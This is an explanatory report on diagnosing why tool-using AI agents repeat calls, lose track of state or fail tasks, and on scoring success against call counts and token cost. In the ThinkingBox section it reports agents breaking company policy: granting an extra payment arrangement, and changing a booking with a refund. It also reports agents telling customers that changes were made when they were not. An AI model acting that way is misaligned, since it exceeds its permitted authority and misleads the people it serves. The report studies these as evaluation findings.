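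Counting an agent's calls after an error does not explain why it made them. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) classed 48.6% of failed runs as "ineffective continuation", in which the agent kept using tools heavily after an error but did not recover. Its cut-offs for heavy use were medians, so a share near half is unsurprising. The label covers both agents that had unclear error messages and agents that ignored clear ones.

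A call can also succeed without returning everything the agent needs. Catovic (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, describes a data agent at the software company Funnel. The open model GLM-5.2 executed the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs (Catovic does not say which), the model was trying to retrieve more data from a tool that could show only a 20-row preview.

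Counting errors would not have revealed this problem, because every call succeeded. It appeared in a comparison that randomly assigned tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM was faster per response, at 7.8 seconds to Opus's 18.1, but it averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11, and its tasks took 14% longer.

The preview is a plausible cause, but Catovic doesn't report testing it separately. Some of the agent's saved instructions also named tables and fields that did not exist, and the harness had too few safeguards against repetition. Opus worked despite most of these faults, so the model mattered too. A tester could add one line to the result, such as "Showing 20 of 3,412 rows; this tool cannot return more", and run the same request again. If GLM then stopped repeating the query, the unlabelled preview would be the likely cause.

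### Losing track of hidden state

The welding study by Ajenifujah and colleagues shows how changing the harness can confirm a diagnosis. The tools in that study read only the last weld loaded. Six models answered each of six questions about batches of welds three times. One question was which weld in a group had the highest probability of a worn tool. Accuracy ranged from 39% for gpt-4.1 to 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

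The researchers then ran four of the questions again with fuller logs and traced each failure. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the value that decided the answer | 10 |
| The agent had the right value but drew the wrong conclusion | 4 |
| The agent invented arguments for a tool | 1 |

All 15 failures came from the agent's use of the tools, but the design guaranteed this. The researchers calculated the correct answers with the same programs the tools ran, so a faulty measurement could not make an answer count as wrong. The audit therefore shows how these agents failed, but not whether agents or measuring tools cause more errors in factories.

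The categories also split up what looks like a single problem. In nine of the failures, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading any and then named the first weld on the list. Five of these failures are in the first row of the table and four are in the second, so a tester who looked only at the totals could miss the pattern.

As described earlier, gpt-4.1 made no errors once the researchers allowed only one call per response. This is strong evidence that issuing several calls at once triggered the failures. Ajenifujah and colleagues are working on a more direct test of hidden state, which would require the agent to name the weld in every reading call.

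To test whether the wording of the question mattered, they also wrote nine versions of each of three questions, from a bare instruction to a long story with an irrelevant detail, and ran the 27 prompts three times with each model. Accuracy was 54% for gpt-4.1, 72% for gpt-4.1-mini and between 85% and 99% for the others. It did not fall steadily as the wording became more complicated. Earlier failures also recurred. On one question, gpt-4.1-mini named the first weld in 16 of 27 attempts. Misreading is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the prompts varied in complexity and were not designed to be ambiguous.

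Two of the questions show how a test can mislead someone looking for causes. One asked how many of eight welds the classifier had labelled with less than 99% confidence, and the correct answer was zero. An agent that read the last weld eight times would also have answered zero, so the 18 correct answers out of 18 don't show whether agents kept track of the loaded weld. The other question asked for the highest of eight probabilities, five of which were almost exactly 1. Every error the Claude models made in the wording test was on this question, including nine by Opus 4.7. These errors came from differences of a few billionths between probabilities, so changing the tools' descriptions would probably not have prevented them.

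An agent can also lose track of its own progress. In an example from *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), an agent that needs the services of several banks looks up the first one twice and never moves on to the next. *MEMTRACK* (2025) found similar repeats after longer gaps. One GPT-5 agent opened the same ticket in its 8th and 25th calls. Another read its unread messages in its 11th and 23rd calls, which could be sensible if new messages had arrived.

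The tester checks this diagnosis by restoring the run to just before the repeated call and adding a short list of what the agent has already looked up. The list should contain only information from earlier results. If it also includes an instruction about what to do next, the tester can't tell whether the reminder or the instruction helped.

### Failing to recognise that the work is done

*CostBench* (2025), a test of how cheaply agents can complete tasks, found that some agents kept calling tools after reaching the goal. The researchers attribute this to the agents' poor awareness that the task was complete. The second export in the invented trace might have the same cause, since the table already existed.

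*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a 16-step genetic analysis using an open model with 30 billion parameters. When the harness detects identical repeated calls, it prompts the model to stop using tools and summarise the step. The prompt ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the model continued to its limit of 200 calls.

Guo and colleagues attribute the loops to the model's failure to detect that a task is complete, and some of their other results support this. A separate program checked the output files from 16 runs of the analysis and found six steps in which the model had used all 200 calls even though the work was already finished. In another nine steps, the model reported failure although its output was valid.

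The 12 successful interruptions are weaker evidence about the cause, because an instruction to stop using tools can end a loop whatever caused it. After those 12 loops ended, eight of the steps succeeded and four failed. Three of the four failures were in one step, gstacks, where every loop stopped but every attempt failed. The model may have been stuck on unfinished work in that step. The researchers also ran a controlled test of the prompt, but they used simple scripted programs in place of the language model. That test confirms that the harness works as designed, but it doesn't show why the real model looped.

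A better test would restore a loop to the same point each time and compare the effects of three messages: "Continue", "Stop and summarise", and "The required file exists and has passed its checks". Only the third includes the information that the work is complete. If it ends more loops than "Continue" does, and the steps then succeed, a likely cause of the loops is that the model did not recognise that the work was complete.

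For step 7 of the invented trace, the tester should first replace the result "file saved" with "table C saved as scan7.csv". If the agent no longer makes the second export, the original confirmation was probably too vague. If the agent still makes it, the tester can add to the result that every part of the request is complete.

### Comparing these causes with ToolFailBench

Published lists of failures often describe what an agent did but not why. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 requests that needed a tool and 250 that did not. It has four main categories of failure.

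| Category | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | The model made no valid call when it needed one | Whether it trusted its memory, wrote the call badly or ran out of space |
| Result-Ignore | It called a tool but did not use the result | Whether it misunderstood the result or preferred its own answer |
| Output-Fabrication | It added invented details to the answer | Why it added them; invented arguments are a separate problem |
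| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | It called a tool for a request that needed none | Whether it misread the request or calls tools by habit |

The categories show differences that an overall score would hide. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of the requests that needed none, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, never did. But ToolFailBench has no category for repeats or misread requests. Each model has one chance to use its tools and must then answer without them, so it can't call one again after seeing a result. The seven error types in ToolScan, an earlier scheme that *Beyond the Leaderboard* summarises, include repeated calls but again only describe the behaviour.

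The harness may have caused some of the Tool-Skips. Soni limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and the same limit stopped many models in *ToolBottleneckBench* before they made their first call.

Result-Ignore is a useful addition to the seven causes because an agent that ignores a result may call the same tool again. Soni's method can help detect this. Each tool returns a value the model probably wouldn't guess, so an answer based on memory is easy to spot. In the invented program, `count_objects` could return an unusual number of cells for a test scan. If the agent repeats the call and then reports a more typical number, it has probably ignored the result.

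## Checking the scores against task success and cost

Developers usually fix wrong or repeated calls to complete more tasks or lower the bill, but the fixes may not achieve either. Suppose the agent in the invented program makes the four reference calls in the right order, then exports an older table under the same file name. It passes the in-order match and its recall is 1, but the user opens the wrong table.

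### When the calls work but the task fails

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied such failures with ThinkingBox, Microsoft's software for testing agents on office work. Its benchmark has 507 workflows, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A language model plays the user and gives some details only if the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the records in the simulated databases with those that a correct run would leave. Each of 18 models attempted every workflow 20 times, starting from the same records each time.

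For 12 of the models, the researchers checked how many of the 79,853 failed runs would have passed a simpler test.

| Simpler test | Failed runs that pass |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final message that asked nothing | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no error | 67.2% |

Even the strictest of these tests passes 53,697 failed runs. Only 41,827 runs succeeded in total, so at least 56% of the runs that pass the test are failures.

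These tests are much weaker than a comparison with reference calls, because they don't check whether the agent chose the right tool or arguments. In 78% of the failed runs, at least one record had a wrong value, and argument rules might have caught many of those errors. The third test looks only at the last result. When Li and colleagues sorted failures by type, about 80% on average contained an error or unsuccessful lookup that the agent never recovered from. A tester who followed up every error would therefore find many of the failures that this test misses.

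In other runs, every call worked. One customer asked an insurer for more time to pay $210. The company allowed her two such arrangements a year, but the agent looked up her history, saw that she had already had two, and granted a third.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes the opposite case, in which an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking has no such request. In a later post, Microsoft reports that in 15 of 20 attempts at one task, Qwen3.8-27B broke company policy by changing a traveller's room and refunding money, then told the traveller that the change was done.

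Grading the records can also seem harsh. In one run, a customer asked about the status of a ticket for a missing parcel, got the right answer and thanked the agent. The run failed because the agent had not put the ticket on hold, as company policy required. The simulated user may also cause errors. Automatic judges flagged unsupported statements by the user in about 10% of the conversations they checked, although human reviewers confirmed these flags much less often than the judges' other labels.

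### Do fewer calls lead to better answers?

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 259 science problems with a collection of 1,780 tools. GPT-5 averaged 3.41 tool calls per problem and solved 41.3% of the problems. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged 16.55 calls and solved 23.4%.

This doesn't show that Qwen would solve more problems if it made fewer calls, because the two models differ in much more than their call counts. Without any tools, GPT-5 solved 32.3% and Qwen 18.4%, a gap of 13.9 points, compared with 17.9 points with tools. Across all the models, the correlation between calls and success was only −0.18, so differences in call counts accounted for about 3% of the variation in success.

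Failure can also cause extra calls. On a problem about twisted rods, a small Qwen model made six different calls and then repeated the same two stress calculations until it reached the limit of 50 rounds. Stopping it after the sixth call would have saved 44 rounds but would not have solved the problem. On another problem, one model correctly counted the chlorine atoms in a compound after 13 rounds, most of them fruitless, while another gave a wrong answer after three.

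A better comparison uses the same model before and after a change. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples of scientific tool use, it made fewer calls and its success rate rose from 23.4% to 30.1%. But its success rate without tools also rose, by 4.9 points, so the training did more than reduce the number of calls.

### Training a model to make fewer calls

After diagnosing removable calls in GAIA traces, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with CARE-PO, a method that rewards correct answers and low call counts together:

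reward = value of the answer × efficiency factor

A correct answer has a value of 1, and a wrong answer has a value of at most 0.3, depending on how much of the necessary evidence the agent found. The score is this value multiplied by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which falls as the agent uses more calls relative to a budget that the researchers set for each task before training. A correct run therefore scores at least 0.5, which is more than the maximum of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 for a wrong run.

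Each trained model can work in a low-effort or high-effort mode, depending on the prompt. The table shows averages over three runs of 165 GAIA questions.

| Model | Success | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| 27B, before training | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| 27B, low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| 27B, high effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |
| 9B, before training | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| 9B, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| 9B, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |

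At 27B, the low-effort setting halved the calls and raised success by 6.1 points. The reduction in calls did not necessarily cause the improvement, since the training also rewarded correct answers. When the researchers instead stated a call budget in the untrained 9B model's prompt, success fell to 35.4% and the average number of calls rose slightly, to 8.50.

Many of the calls that training removed had probably been useless. Before training, the 9B model reached the cap of 20 calls in 15.6% of its runs, and almost all of those runs ended in a wrong answer. After training, at low effort, it reached the cap in 1.4% of runs. This drop accounted for more than half of the reduction in calls. However, the researchers' judge labelled 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

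The loss of necessary calls may explain why the 9B model's success rate fell on four other sets of questions at both effort levels. Most of these questions need only two steps, so there are few unnecessary calls to cut. On one set, 2Wiki, the success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The 27B model's success rate did not change significantly on any of the four sets.

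Ye and colleagues also trained the 27B model with a rival method, OTC-PO, which compares the number of calls in each run with the fewest calls in any correct run from the same group of attempts. The target therefore shrinks as the model's runs get shorter. Late in training, the model averaged 0.01 calls per run. Such an agent would make almost no repeated calls or wrong tool choices, but only because it had almost stopped using its tools. For the GAIA comparison, the researchers used an earlier version of this model, which made 5.57 calls per question and answered 52.1% correctly.

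### Combining success and calls in one score

Ye and colleagues also report a single score for each agent:

combined score = success × (1 − calls / cap)

With a cap of 20, the untrained 9B model scores 0.402 × (1 − 8.26/20) = 0.402 × 0.587 = 0.236. The trained model scores 0.330 at low effort and 0.341 at high effort.

The cap sets the price of a call. For small changes, each additional call leaves the score unchanged only if it raises the success rate by about

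success / (cap − calls)

For the untrained 9B model, that is 0.402/11.74, or 3.4 percentage points per call. It would be 1.0 point if the formula used a cap of 50, and 0.4 with a cap of 100. A developer who chooses the cap only to stop runaway agents therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much accuracy to give up for one fewer call.

Changing the cap can reverse a ranking. Among 4B models, the OTC-PO model answered 28.1% of GAIA questions with an average of 4.14 calls per question, while the CARE-PO model at high effort answered 31.9% with an average of 7.60.

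| Cap in the formula | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.223 | 0.198 |
| 50 | 0.258 | 0.271 |

These are the same runs scored in two ways. Raising the cap in the harness as well could change the runs themselves.

An agent that makes no calls gets a combined score equal to its success rate. If it answered 24% of the questions from memory, it would score 0.240, higher than the untrained 9B model, even though that model answered 40.2%. Reporting success and calls separately would make this difference clear.

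Shen and colleagues use another combined score. A failed run gets 0, and a successful run gets the length of the reference solution divided by its own length, up to a maximum of 1. The invented trace would get 4/7, or 0.57. The score ignores the length of failed runs, so a run that fails after three calls gets the same 0 as one that fails after 50. A valid approach can also lose points because it is longer than the reference, as the researchers acknowledge. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 0.26, although it solved only 32.0% of the problems. GPT-5 averaged 0.24 and solved 41.3%.

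### Why later calls cost more

A looping agent's model normally rereads the whole conversation, including every earlier result, before each step. Suppose that the instructions, tool descriptions and request take up *p* tokens, and that each call and its result add *r* tokens. An agent that makes *n* calls, one at a time, and then ends the run with a message processes

(*n* + 1)*p* + *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

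input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. If *p* is 2,000 and *r* is 1,000, the four reference calls in the invented example need 20,000 input tokens and the seven calls in the trace need 44,000. The agent made 75% more calls than necessary but used 120% more tokens. The model reads the result of step 3 five times and the result of step 7 only once, so an unneeded result costs more if it comes early.

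In Ye and colleagues' runs, tool results averaged 13,100 tokens per question for the untrained 9B model, but it processed 104,400 tokens of input. Training the model to use low effort reduced calls by 59% and input tokens by 67%.

Token use depends on the number of model responses as well as the number of calls, because the model reads the conversation only once for calls issued together. Across all ThinkingBox workflows, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 made similar numbers of calls, 10.38 and 11.05 per run. But on travel tasks, Opus 5 averaged 12.2 responses per run at about 41,400 tokens each, and GPT-5.4 averaged 7.2 at about 27,400. The totals were roughly 505,000 tokens per run for Opus 5 and 197,000 for GPT-5.4. Full plans save tokens for the same reason. Since repeated tokens are often cheaper, a tester should report them separately from new ones.

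### What a successful run costs

An agent whose failed runs cost little can look efficient if the tester reports only the cost per run. The tester can avoid this by dividing the total cost, including failed runs, by the number of successes. Li and colleagues estimated these costs from token counts and September 2026 prices.

| Model | Calls per run | Success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
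| GPT-5.6-sol | 10.55 | 61.9% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.05 | 65.4% | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.38 | 66.5% | $0.48 |
| o3-pro | 7.52 | 19.3% | $18.80 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.56 | 0.2% | $3.13 |

Of the 18 models, o3-pro and MiniMax-M2.5 made the fewest calls and cost the most per success. o3-pro cost so much per success because its tokens are far more expensive than the other models'. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest total bill, but it succeeded in only 19 of 10,140 runs.

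The cheapest model per success may not be the cheapest for someone who needs the same task to work every time, which pass^k measures. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.29 per success, more than twice as much as GPT-5.6-sol, but it completed 231 workflows in all 20 attempts, compared with 82 for GPT-5.6-sol. Its total bill comes to $7.45 for each workflow it completed every time, compared with $9.76 for GPT-5.6-sol.

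A tester comparing two versions of an agent learns more from the number of tokens used per additional success than from the average per success. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA questions. With one attempt per question, it answered 38.3% correctly and used 9,162 tokens per question. Allowing up to seven attempts, with a critique after each, raised accuracy to 46.0% and token use to 46,567. The extra 37,405 tokens per question produced 7.7 more correct answers per hundred questions. That is about 486,000 tokens for each additional correct answer, compared with about 24,000 per correct answer for the single-attempt agent.

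Even that price is optimistic. Simhadri stopped the retries as soon as an answer was correct, which an agent in normal use couldn't know.

### A report on the invented example

The table below compares the looping agent's seven-call run with the run in which the single-shot agent called `measure_area` instead of `count_objects`. Both agents could choose from twelve tools and make up to 20 calls. The token counts use the same assumptions as before, and the single-shot agent's model reads only the first 2,000 tokens.

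A report on a full test set can use the same rows, with averages and 95% intervals instead of single values. It should also state the model version, the harness settings, the number of requests and the number of runs per request.

| Measure | Looping agent | Single-shot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct table exported | Yes | No |
| Precision by call | 4/7 = 0.57 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall by call | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
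| Matched calls with correct arguments | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Exact repeats | 2 of 7 calls | 0 of 4 calls |
| Removable calls | 3 of 7 calls | Not scored, because the run failed |
| Total calls | 7 | 4 |
| Input tokens | 44,000 | 2,000 |
| Success × (1 − calls/20) | 0.65 | 0 |
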